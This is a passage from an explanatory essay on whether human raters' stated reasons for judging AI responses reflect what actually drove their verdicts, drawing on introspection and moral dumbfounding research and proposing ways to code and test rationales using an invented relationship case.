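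A factual claim in a rationale may therefore be a confabulation. An objector who writes "She must have gone through his phone to get these" may have pictured the phone while she was judging, or she may have disliked the request and thought of the phone only when the form asked her why. If she pictured it while judging, telling her that the partner sent the messages should remove her objection. If she thought of it afterwards, she will probably still object and may find another fact to support her verdict. Six rationales that mention a phone are still a good reason to clarify the case, but some of those six raters may object even after the clarification.

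In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked volunteers about two ways of saving five people from a runaway train. They found that 89 per cent thought it permissible to turn the train towards one person, and 11 per cent thought it permissible to push a man in front of it. The researchers coded explanations from 597 people who accepted the first and rejected the second, but excluded 267 whose answers were blank or added an assumption. Only 30 per cent of the remaining people named any factual difference between the cases as the basis of their judgments. For two stories that differed only in whether a death was a means or a side effect, 3 out of 23 people did.

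Some of the people who failed this test may still have reported their thoughts accurately. A common answer was to cite the number of lives saved in the first case and a rule against killing in the second. People may have had both thoughts, but these do not explain why the rule did not apply to the first case. Similarly, a rater's reason for a single verdict may be an honest account of what she had in mind and still be a poor guide to what she will say about the next case.

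### What judges leave out of their reasons

Judges explain their decisions for a living, so they have more practice at it than volunteers on a website. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The researchers varied a weak precedent and the description of the defendant. According to a summary reproduced in *Decision-making* (Bownds, 2017), the two defendants differed in nationality, biography and attitude, none of which should have affected the legal outcome.

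The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the defendant did affect them. The rates at which judges upheld the original ruling differed by 45 per cent between the two men. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, and did not mention the defendant's characteristics. A researcher who coded only the reasons would have concluded that the precedent mattered and the defendant did not.

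The defendant's effect on judges' decisions is less certain than the precedent's. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries. Precedent again had hardly any effect, and irrelevant facts about the defendant had a larger estimated effect.

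Who gives the reasons may also matter. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making?* (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 law students on the same kind of case. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the law, and the students' did the opposite. Their written reasons also differed. So even if one group of raters reports its reasons accurately, another group may not.

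### Not knowing and not saying

The judges may have known more than they wrote. A judge is not supposed to rule against a defendant because of his attitude or nationality, so a judge who realised she had done this would be unlikely to say so in her opinion. Her written reasons would look the same as those of a judge who didn't know these things had influenced her.

Other studies separate the two better. Hall and colleagues gave people several chances to say they had noticed something wrong, and reported that many seemed surprised to learn about the trick. Cushman and colleagues' volunteers had little reason to hide a belief that using someone as a means is worse than harming him as a side effect, since many philosophers have openly defended it. So when 22 per cent of the explanations for those pairs expressed uncertainty about how to justify the ratings, the writers most likely did not know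 why they had judged as they did.

What a developer can do depends on whether raters know their own reasons. Suppose a rater in the invented case objects because she dislikes the user, who comes across as jealous, but writes about the partner's privacy. If she knows about her dislike and is embarrassed by it, anonymity and permission to give personal reasons may persuade her to mention it. The developer could offer these to a random half of the raters and see whether that half mentions such reasons more often than the rest. If she doesn't know, a better question won't help much, and the developer will have to change how the user comes across and see whether the verdicts change.

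### The case for trusting people's reports

The best-known opponents of Nisbett and Wilson were the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats their dispute as typical of how polarised opinion on introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon argued that the reliability of a report depends on what the person has to do to produce it. A person who says her thoughts aloud as she has them is reporting what is already in her mind. If she has to explain herself later, she may have forgotten those thoughts and have to infer what they were. She must also infer the answer if the question concerns something she never attended to.

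By this account, the usual request for a rationale is a poor way to find out what caused a verdict, because it comes after the verdict and calls for an explanation. A developer could instead have a few raters think aloud while they read the case, without asking them to justify anything. This would show whether they thought of a phone before or after they made up their minds. It would not reveal influences they weren't aware of, and speaking aloud to a researcher might affect the verdict.

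Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had not tested whether people could do better if they were interrupted mid-judgment or coached in introspection. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues studied coaching in 2013. In their method, an interviewer helps the person return to the moment of choosing and describe it in detail, instead of asking for a justification. This would be too slow for thousands of ratings, but a developer could use it with several raters from each side of an important disagreement. The interviewer would have to avoid suggesting answers.

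In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks challenged the broader evidence for unconscious influences, arguing that many studies test awareness badly, for instance by asking too late or about the wrong thing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection to the stocking experiment. It argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that introspection properly applies only to the process.

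A shopper might compare the stockings from left to right, find no difference and choose the last pair she examined. She could report all of this accurately and still deny that the pair's position on the table made it seem better. This is a fair objection to drawing sweeping conclusions from the stockings study. But the shoppers did not say that they had found no difference. A developer also often needs to know what caused a judgment, as well as the steps the rater took to reach it. If raters tend to prefer whichever response they read last, the developer needs to know that, whether or not it counts as a failure of introspection.

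### Choosing homes and films

The strongest recent evidence for the accuracy of people's reports comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options varied on nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby, or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices.

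The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those people. Morris and colleagues suggest that older studies underestimated people's insight because they assumed that everyone weighs every attribute. Only 40 per cent of these participants did so, while the rest took shortcuts.

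Participants were less accurate at reporting which short cuts they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified their whole method correctly, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. They seem to have known which factors mattered to them better than how they used those factors to choose.

Morris and colleagues also compared participants with outsiders, as Nisbett and Wilson had demanded. They showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they inferred the participant's weights. The participants were not paid for accuracy, but their average correlation was still higher than the outsiders', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So they were not just inferring their weights from their own choices or relying on common beliefs about what people want in a home. They may have known things about themselves that an outsider could not, but outsiders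 from similar backgrounds did no better than others, which counts against one version of that explanation.

These results are compatible with the failures in the earlier experiments. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that participants had seen named in every choice. In the earlier experiments, position was not listed as an attribute of the stockings, and the boxcar stories did not label one death as a means and another as a side effect. People also have little to be embarrassed about when they choose between homes or films.

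The task also differed from writing a rationale because participants described a tendency across 100 choices, and a person can be right about her general priorities but wrong about what decided one case. A developer who wants to know how much raters care about a third party's privacy might therefore learn more by having them judge many varied requests and then asking about their overall priorities. The developer could also check their answers more easily by comparing them with their verdicts.

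### What can raters be expected to report well?

None of these experiments used AI responses, but they suggest which parts of a rationale deserve more trust. People seem to report a consideration most accurately when they can see it in the case, put it into ordinary words and acknowledge it without embarrassment. "He isn't here to give his side" and "she has to decide whether to stay with him" both meet all three conditions, so these points are more likely to have influenced the verdict, though a rater could also have chosen them because they sound like good reasons.

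The codes will miss considerations that people report badly, and they may miss more on one side than the other. Suppose the approvers care about the user's freedom to run her own life, which is easy to name, while some objectors are reacting to the use of her partner's words to catch him out. The approvers' rationales would look clear and consistent. The objectors' rationales would mix privacy concerns, doubts about lie detection and guesses about a phone, and a developer might conclude that they had no settled reason to object.

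Assumptions about the facts are harder to classify. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know a good deal about what they were paying attention to, so a rater who pictured the user scrolling through her partner's phone can probably say so. But a rater may also add that detail later if she needs a reason for her judgment. The follow-up question about where the messages came from should therefore come before the request for a rationale.

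## Does "it's just wrong" mean that a rater has no reason?

Some raters mention no consideration. In the invented case, an objector might write only "It's just wrong to help with this." This is an unsupported declaration, a rationale that merely restates the verdict. A developer might conclude that the rater has no reason for objecting and give her vote less weight. Psychologists have argued for 25 years over whether that conclusion is justified. They use the term moral dumbfounding for holding on to a moral judgement without being able to give a reason for it.

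### A story written to be harmless

The idea comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a report that never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In its best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and decide not to do it again. They keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. The researchers wrote the story so that the usual reasons for condemning incest would not apply.

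An interviewer asked about 30 students at the University of Virginia whether what the siblings did was OK, then challenged those who said no, mainly by arguing that nobody had come to harm and that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting. At first 20 per cent of the students approved, and by the end 32 per cent did. Many of the others eventually said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why.

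Jonathan Haidt, one of the researchers, concluded that a moral judgement usually begins as a quick intuition, in this case a flash of revulsion, and that people look for reasons afterwards. In an interview with Sommers (2005), he called knowing that something is wrong and explaining why "completely separate processes". Some of the students were flustered when they ran out of reasons, but others seemed comfortable.

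The figures alone do not support such a broad conclusion. The 68 per cent who still disapproved kept their verdict through an argument, but that does not show how many of them had no reason for it. Stronger evidence is that students made more unsupported declarations about Julie and Mark than about Kohlberg's dilemma of Heinz and the stolen drug. A set of lecture notes, also called *Moral Dumbfounding*, points out that later critics have not tested this contrast.

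### Counting the signs

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, measured dumbfounding by counting two responses, admitting to having no reason and making an unsupported declaration. In interviews about four stories, the rates were 17 per cent for admissions and 9 per cent for declarations.

They then put the task on a computer. When the possible answers included an unsupported declaration, many people chose it. In the next version, the researchers replaced that option with an admission of having no reason, and 20 per cent of a college sample and 16 per cent of an online sample chose it. Including people who made unsupported declarations in their written answers raised these figures to 32 and 24 per cent.

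The estimate therefore depends heavily on the format and the codebook. A developer who puts "it's just wrong" on a menu of considerations will probably get that answer more often than one who asks for free text. At least a third of the people in the higher estimates were counted only because the researchers treated a declaration as a sign of having no reason, which critics dispute.

### What the students still believed

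Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people condemned the siblings because they did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings and those close to them (20). All 24 rated at least one part of the story 40 or less.

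In a second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. Those 21 could choose from five reasons based on harm, such as "it will harm them emotionally" or "it could have harmed them emotionally", and add their own. They could also choose a sixth statement, that they had no strong reason at this point but just felt it was wrong. The interviewer then recited a speech about the siblings' precautions, ending with an assurance that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked again for their verdict and reasons.

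Nobody changed their verdict, but 17 of the 19 students who heard the speech dropped at least one reason. The 21 who disapproved went from listing an average of 2.04 reasons to 0.28. Fifteen chose the sixth statement, two of them before the speech. Most of these students showed the usual signs of being dumbfounded, but when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not accept that the act would have no bad consequences, and 19 could not accept that it would leave the relationship unharmed.

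Students even withdrew reasons that the speech had not answered. One was "it could have harmed them," which is still a reason when no harm occurs, just as driving drunk is reckless even if the driver gets home safely. Of the 17 students who had given a reason like this or appealed to a moral rule, 15 withdrew at least one such reason. Seven of the ten who had appealed to a rule went on to say that they had no strong reason.

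The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, and all of them agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons about harm. Six could not explain why they had dropped them. Most of the others said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

This is good evidence that an argument can change what people say without changing what they believe. It also shows that we learn little from the sixth statement, because a student who expects the relationship to suffer, and has just heard that this doesn't count, can honestly say she has no strong reason "at this point".

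The study is weaker evidence about what produced the verdicts. Students answered the questions about belief last, so a student may have expected harm because she already thought the act was wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that she still had a reason because she sincerely held the belief. That is a fair reply to the claim that she had no reason, but it doesn't show whether the belief or the verdict came first.

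### One student in 53

In their third study, Royzman and colleagues spread the questions over several weeks so students would be less likely to adjust their beliefs to fit a recent verdict. Fifty-three students judged the story and wrote down why. Four weeks later, they said whether they believed it was harmless. They also chose between the view that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if somebody gets hurt and the view that it is wrong in itself.

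The researchers counted students as having no reason to disapprove only if they believed that the act in the story was harmless and that only harm would make it wrong. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had disapproved. When the researchers interviewed these four, one reversed her verdict and another gave up the view that only harm matters. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth admitted that his answers were inconsistent but did not reconcile them. By this strict definition, one of the 53 students was dumbfounded.

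A comparison within the sample is better evidence of whether reasons matter. Of the 14 students without a reason by this definition, 29 per cent had disapproved, compared with about 82 per cent of the other 39. We would expect this if people's verdicts depend on their reasons, although people who found the act revolting may also have been less willing to believe it was harmless. When the researchers used both disgust and disbelief about the relationship to predict verdicts, only disbelief was significant. But they measured disgust about six weeks after the verdict and asked only about gagging, nausea and loss of appetite, so they could have missed a milder aversion.

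Twenty of the 53 students had explained their verdict by making an unsupported declaration, such as "It is immoral", or just by calling the act incest. Four weeks later, these students were more likely than the others to say that breaking a norm is wrong in itself (p = 0.009). They may have been stating a rule they regard as basic. Interviews in the second study support this reading. Six students began with a bare declaration, and all six spelled out a rule when the interviewer asked them to say more.

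Yet a rule that sounds basic may rest on a further reason. When the researchers asked students why breaking a norm is wrong in itself, 71 per cent pointed to bad consequences for people more widely. In the invented case, an objector who writes "You don't pick through other people's messages" may believe that couples would stop confiding in each other if everyone did. Part of her rationale would then be a prediction that evidence could support or undermine, even though it reads as a statement of values.

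### Agreeing with a principle and using it

In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) object that agreeing with a principle does not show that it guided the verdict. They imagine a man who turns down a swim because it is too much effort. His friend adds that the place will be crowded, and he agrees. The crowd is a good reason to stay away, but it did not affect his decision. They argue that researchers should credit someone with a principle only if she also mentions it without prompting and applies it in other situations.

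In their largest study, 502 people judged Julie and Mark online and read a series of counterarguments. They then read that the siblings had harmed nobody and answered a question about how there could be anything wrong with what they did. The options were that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong but they could not think of a reason, and that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. The share who could not think of a reason depended on whom the researchers excluded:

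| People excluded | People remaining | Could not think of a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (17.5%) |
| Anyone who doubted that the act was harmless or thought breaking a norm wrong in itself | 84 | 9 (10.7%) |
| Only those who had also mentioned the harm or the norm in their own words | 294 | 52 (17.7%) |
| The same, but counting harm only for people who also applied that principle consistently | 345 | 69 (20.0%) |

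The second row uses the rule from Royzman and colleagues. The main argument against that rule concerns people who approved of the act. Of the 125 people who said there was nothing wrong, 66 doubted that the act was harmless or thought that breaking a norm is wrong in itself. They had a supposed reason to condemn the siblings but did not, so agreeing with a principle is clearly not enough to produce the verdict. Such agreement could still have contributed to the verdict among people who did condemn the act, since someone can expect harm and approve anyway because she thinks adults may take their own risks.

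The consistency test is too strict. To pass it, people had to disapprove of boxing, contact sports and any activity that might harm the people taking part. In the first study to use these questions, only one of 111 people passed. But someone can coherently think that boxers may risk injury and that a brother and sister should not risk their relationship. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may have narrower principles about harm than the one tested.

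They make a better point about social pressure. The interviews that reduced four cases of dumbfounding to one also put pressure on students, because the interviewer showed them their inconsistencies and invited them to revise their answers. Pressure can therefore remove the signs of dumbfounding as well as create them. In an online survey with no interviewer, people still said they could not think of a reason. But just before they were asked what was wrong, they read that nobody had been harmed. Someone who didn't believe this may still have thought that harm was no longer an acceptable answer.

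### Risk, other stories and divided attention

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, propose that people can have a reason to condemn what Julie and Mark did even if it ended harmlessly, because the two took a risk and were lucky. To test this, the researchers gave 636 people either a version of the story in which the two are first cousins or a story about a laboratory assistant who eats flesh from a donated body. Some people also read three ways the act could have caused harm, such as a pregnancy. The others read three neutral changes to the story, such as a holiday in Switzerland.

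Reading about the risks raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 on a seven-point scale for the cousins, and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the laboratory assistant. Risk can therefore affect these verdicts, though the changes were small. The researchers supplied the risks, so the experiment does not show that people would otherwise have thought of them. Stanley and colleagues suggest that many people respond to risk but find it hard to put into words. If so, a rater may have a reason without being able to state it.

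Most of this research used Western participants. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the same final question to people in China, people from India, and a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. They recruited largely through universities, so the samples do not represent those populations. Researchers disagree about what unsupported declarations mean, so McHugh and colleagues counted only people who said an act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason. Between 9 and 38 per cent gave this answer, depending on the story and the sample. Among people asked about four stories, between 39 and 50 per cent gave it at least once.

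Some of these stories have an obvious victim. In one, a character pushes a man off a bridge to save five people. In the Indian sample, 26 per cent said that this was wrong but that they could not think of a reason. They had presumably thought of the man's death, so they may have meant that they had no answer to the case for saving five people, which they had just read. McHugh and colleagues would still call this dumbfounding, because the counterarguments had rebutted the original reason. But a developer should code a rater who cannot answer an objection differently from one who never had a reason.

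People may also fail to give reasons because they are distracted. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), a preregistered study of 1,686 people, found that extra demands on attention made people less likely to give reasons and more likely to be dumbfounded. McHugh and others had earlier found that such demands reduced reason-giving in two studies but not in two more. According to the lecture notes, Haidt and Björklund reported in 2008 that they increased dumbfounding without changing people's judgements. A rater near the end of a long session might likewise write "it's just wrong" about a case that she could have explained an hour earlier. The developer can check for this by recording each case's position in the session and seeing whether bare declarations become more common towards the end.

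### A code for bare declarations

Researchers have coded the same words in opposite ways. In 2017, McHugh and colleagues treated unsupported declarations as a sign of dumbfounding. In 2020, McHugh and colleagues coded such declarations as statements of a norm, to match their critics' reading. If they had kept the 2017 rule, another 50 of the 502 people could have counted as dumbfounded, raising the rate from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent.

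A developer can avoid taking sides by using three codes. The first is for rationales that only restate the verdict, such as "it's just wrong" or "it's fine". The second is for rationales that state a rule or name the act, such as "that's snooping", because these at least show what the rater objects to. The third is for raters who say they cannot explain their verdict.

The first code still covers raters with very different views, so the developer should ask them a follow-up question. Suppose the invented case also says that the partner will never learn that the assistant read his messages:

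| What "it's just wrong" may hide | What the objector might say if asked | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in the stated facts | "He's bound to find out." | She is judging a different case from the one described |
| A rule held as basic | "You don't do that behind someone's back." | The split may be about values, unless the rule rests on a prediction |
| Difficulty in finding words | "It's like being watched, but that's not quite it." | She has a reason that an interview might bring out |
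| No reason | "I honestly don't know." | Her rationale does not help to explain the split |

The follow-up should begin with an open question, such as "What makes it wrong?" If the rater still has nothing to add, the developer can ask whether she has a reason she can't put into words or knows of no reason. The final question in the online studies did not distinguish between these two answers.

A rater who is prompted for a reason may invent something to satisfy the person asking, as some of Cushman and colleagues' volunteers seem to have done by adding facts to the stories. Coders should therefore record whether the rater gave a reason unprompted or only when asked.

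Objectors and approvers should get the same follow-up. The online studies gave counterarguments to people who condemned the act but did not make those who saw nothing wrong with it defend their answer. A developer who copied this design would make objectors look less reasonable than approvers. If three of the eight objectors write "it's just wrong" and five of the twelve approvers write "seems fine to me", the shares are 38 and 42 per cent, and neither side has explained itself better.

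The developer should also keep these raters in the data. A quality check that rejects vague rationales would also remove the verdicts attached to them, which would change the vote if vague rationales were more common on one side. She shouldn't expect the rates from the dumbfounding studies to hold for AI responses. Those studies mostly used stories in which the familiar reasons seem not to apply, whereas raters in most hard cases can point to an obvious consideration, such as the partner's privacy.

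### Arguing with raters

An interviewer who argues against a rater's reason to test how firmly she holds it may lead her to withdraw a reason she still believes. Suppose an objector says, "This will ruin their relationship," and the interviewer replies that, according to the case, the couple stay together and are happy. The objector doesn't believe this but doesn't want to seem difficult, so she says, "Then I suppose I don't have a reason. It just feels wrong." A coder who sees only her last answer will record an unsupported declaration and leave her prediction about the relationship out of the counts. If the interviewer argues only with objectors, only their reasons will be undercounted in this way.

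The developer should therefore collect and code each rater's reasons before anyone challenges them, and keep later answers separate. If a rater then withdraws a reason, the interviewer can ask whether she has stopped believing it or still believes it but thinks it no longer counts. It would also help to tell raters in advance that they are allowed to doubt what the case says and that a moral rule is an acceptable reason.

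Challenging raters can still be useful. A drafter may want to know which objections raters still hold after a good reply, and a rater may realise she has overlooked something and change her mind. But a verdict given after an argument partly reflects the interviewer's skill and persistence, so the developer should not combine it with verdicts from raters who faced no argument.

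## How can a stated reason be tested?

Researchers can test a stated reason only indirectly, by checking what else should be true if it produced the verdict. Suppose a rater says she objects in the invented case because the user searched a partner's phone. If that is her reason, she should stop objecting once she believes that no search took place, and she should usually object to other requests that involve a search.

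### Changing the cited fact

The most direct test is to change the fact a rater cites, keep the rest of the case the same and ask for her verdict again. Cushman and colleagues also changed one feature at a time, but they chose the feature themselves, whereas here it comes from the rater's rationale.

The original panel has too few objectors for this, so suppose a developer shows the case to 500 fresh raters without stating where the messages came from. Two hundred object. Of these, 150 write that the user must have gone through her partner's phone, and 50 give only other reasons. The developer tells a random half of each group that he sent her the messages. The other half learn something irrelevant, such as that the couple met at university. Everyone votes again, and some objectors switch to approval:

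| Objectors | Switched after learning that he sent the messages | Switched after an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Cited the phone | 45 of 75 (60%) | 9 of 75 (12%) |
| Did not cite it | 4 of 25 (16%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |

The developer needs the right-hand column because some people change their minds whenever someone asks them twice. The relevant detail raised switching by 48 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 61) among raters who had cited the phone, and by 4 points (−15 to 23) among the other objectors. The difference between the effects is 44 points (21 to 67).

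The second row helps rule out the explanation that raters switched because they took "he sent them to her" as a hint that the developer wants them to approve. The objectors who had not mentioned the phone read the same words, and few of them switched. Adding an irrelevant detail would not test this explanation, because it would give no such hint.

The objection therefore seems to have depended on the belief about the phone for about half of the raters who cited it. The test cannot show which raters these were, because about 9 of the 45 who switched would probably have switched anyway. If only 10 of the 75 had switched, the developer would have had little reason to think that the belief affected their verdicts.

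Thirty of the 75 still object. Some may have thought of the phone only when the form asked for a reason. Others may have had two reasons, each sufficient on its own, such as being troubled by the search and thinking it unfair to judge a man who isn't there to answer. Removing the search would not change such a rater's verdict, even though she reported one of her reasons accurately. The developer can reduce this problem by asking raters at the start to give all their reasons and say which would have been enough alone.

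Others may not want to reverse themselves a few minutes after voting. To estimate how many, the developer can show a clarified version of the case to people who have not yet voted, as suggested earlier for unclear cases. In the invented figures, 40 per cent of the objectors who cited the phone and 84 per cent of the rest still object after the relevant detail. At those rates, 102 of the 200 objectors would still object. If no approver changes her mind, that is about 20 per cent of the original 500 raters. If only 10 per cent of the new raters object to the clarified case, reluctance to switch may account for about half of the remaining objections.

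A rationale can also pass this test when it isn't the rater's real reason. The user seems less jealous if her partner sent her the messages himself, so a rater who objected out of dislike for her might switch too. The developer could try a version in which the partner sent her these messages but she has searched his phone before. That would preserve the bad impression, though some raters would suspect that she had searched it again.

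The same method works for some reasons based on values. A developer can test "He isn't here to give his side" by having the partner sit beside the user and join the conversation. "It isn't a chatbot's place to judge a relationship" is harder to test, because replacing the chatbot with a counsellor also changes the adviser's training, duties and knowledge of the couple. If a rater's reason is a general rule against examining other people's messages, the developer may not be able to change the relevant fact without replacing the whole case.

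Approvers' reasons also need testing. If an approver writes, "He sent them to her, so she can ask about them," the developer can tell the approver that the user actually took them from his phone. If the approver's verdict stays the same, it probably didn't depend on whether he sent them.

### Asking what the rater believes

Changing the case tests a stated reason only if raters accept the change. Royzman and colleagues found that students who seemed to have run out of reasons often did not believe the act they condemned was harmless. The developer should therefore ask the 75 raters who cited the phone and received the relevant detail to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they think it is that the partner really sent the messages.

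Suppose 12 of the 30 who still object answer below 50, compared with 5 of the 45 who switched. The 12 still think the user probably searched a phone, so their continued objections are not evidence against their rationales. The other 18 believe the new fact and object anyway, which counts against their original explanation unless they had another sufficient reason. It is important to ask both groups because if the raters who switched had doubted the fact just as often, doubt would not explain why the others kept objecting.

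Before changing anything, a developer can also ask raters how likely they think their claims are. A rater who wrote "She must have gone through his phone" should think that a search was likely. If the rater puts the chance at 20 per cent, her rationale overstates her belief, though she may still think that risk is enough to justify a refusal.

The weakness of these questions is that a rater's verdict can influence what the rater believes. A rater who wants to keep objecting has a motive to doubt that the partner sent the messages. The developer could ask a random half of the raters about their beliefs before the second vote and the rest afterwards. If doubt is more common in the group asked afterwards, voting may have produced some of it. But asking beforehand may suggest to raters that the fact is open to doubt.

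### Predicting verdicts on new responses

If a rater has correctly described what she wants from a response, her description should help predict her opinion of responses she has not seen. Hitzig and colleagues ran a group version of this test on their participants' criteria. They used 140 of the 986 CoVal prompts and 982 raters, 685 from the original study and 297 new.

For each prompt, raters ranked three responses: the one the original participants had liked best and two versions of it revised by a language model. For one version, the model applied up to three of the participants' criteria, one at a time. For the other, it made the same number of revisions to improve general helpfulness and clarity, without using the criteria.

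The researchers then scored each response by the criteria it met. Each criterion contributed its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at an average of 5 was worth 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as a criterion that one participant had written and rated at 10. The researchers divided the total by the highest achievable score. They also tried a shorter list of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and scored each response by the share it met.

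When two responses had different scores, raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. This held for both lists and for both returning and new raters. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching its order on 75 per cent of pairs with the full list and 76 per cent with the short one.

The individual figure is lower because even a correct prediction of the crowd's preference is wrong about everyone in the minority. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters take the majority's side on every pair, and the scores identify the majority's choice on three quarters of pairs. They will match 70 per cent of individual verdicts on those pairs and 30 per cent on the rest:

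0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

Whether 60 per cent is impressive depends on how often raters agree with one another. Hitzig and colleagues chart this agreement but do not state the figure in their text. As a rough comparison, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing How Annotators Think* that their raters agreed 59 per cent of the time about which of two responses was more helpful, and they cite 63 per cent from earlier work on the same kind of data. At those rates, the CoVal scores predict a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice would.

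Agreement also limits how well any single ranking can do. If a share *p* of raters prefer one response, the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree is:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 59 per cent corresponds to a split of about 71 to 29. A score that always picked the majority's choice would match 71 per cent of individual verdicts, or fewer if the split varied between pairs. The CoVal scores are about halfway between chance (50 per cent) and that limit. The true limit for CoVal may differ, because its prompts are more contentious than the everyday questions in de Langis and colleagues' study.

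The result also depends on which responses people compare. When two responses had similar scores, the scores predicted preferences only slightly better than chance. For the four original responses to each prompt, the scores matched the crowd's order on only 61 per cent of pairs with the full list and 58 per cent with the short one, even though participants had seen those responses before writing their criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly with the later ones, because the two sets of responses differed.

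If the higher-scored response had won only half of the time, that would have been evidence that the criteria did not describe what people wanted. But predicting rankings correctly does not show that any one rater's reason caused her verdict. The full list averages 15.4 criteria per prompt, while the short list usually has four and predicted the new rankings just as well. A developer could therefore delete most of the criteria, including one that mattered a great deal to a single objector, without losing accuracy.

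A criterion can also predict choices because it is correlated with something else. Raters may say they want evidence and choose responses that cite it, when they actually prefer longer answers. Comparing the two revisions is one way to check for this. If raters prefer the revision based on criteria to the general one, the criteria probably add something beyond polish. Adding three criteria at once would still not show which of them mattered.

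A more individual test would predict each returning rater's choices from her own criteria and from another participant's criteria for the same prompt. If her own criteria predicted her choices no better, they would fail Nisbett and Wilson's standard, which requires a person's account to be more accurate than an outsider's. However, a rater who remembers her criteria may choose new responses to match them.

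### Comparing reasons with patterns of choice

Another approach starts with many choices and looks for the features that predict them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven datasets. They converted each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few features from a larger set. Each dataset had 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. A language model gave each feature a description, such as "uses emojis". Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

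Movva and colleagues checked the features against 5,000 comparisons from Meta's Community Alignment dataset for which raters had explained their choices. They used a language model to judge whether each explanation matched any of the four features active for that comparison. The model matched 60.4 per cent of explanations, compared with 33.3 per cent when they used four randomly chosen inactive features instead.

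The features capture some of what raters write about. But a third of explanations matched features that should have been irrelevant, so a match is easy to get. For example, one active feature, answering directly with concrete, practical suggestions, matched a rater's praise for "helpful and practical tips" on booking a flight, but that praise could describe many good answers.

A match between a rater's explanation and an active feature also does not show that the stated reason influenced her choice. An active feature is a way the two responses differ, and it may or may not predict which one people choose. If the explanation mentions that feature, the rater has probably noticed a real difference. Movva and colleagues add that even features that predict choices may not have caused them.

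The lack of a match also doesn't show that a rater made up her reason. One rater liked a response because it made clear which operating system the design program Sketch runs on. The language model compared this explanation with a feature about impersonal, analytical descriptions and found no match. Her reason was specific, and a list of 32 general features could not easily include it. Movva and colleagues also warn that their numerical representations are unlikely to capture whether a response is correct, so a rater who chose the more accurate response could seem to have chosen it for another reason.

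A rater's explanation can sometimes be more informative than the statistics. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability reduced a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75 per cent of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A rater who wrote that the response did not address the question would have explained the result better than the statistic alone.

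Testing one person's reason against the whole group's choices would also be a mistake. Raters in Community Alignment generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. If one of those raters said she chose a response for its flowing prose, she would seem wrong when compared with the group.

It is fairer to test a rater's stated reasons against her own choices, and the test needs many of them. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, a study of 100 choices between homes or films, found that some people's reports of what had mattered to them were almost perfectly accurate, while others did worse than chance. None of the measures tried, including questionnaires about self-insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate. A developer therefore can't identify trustworthy raters by asking them how well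 they know themselves.

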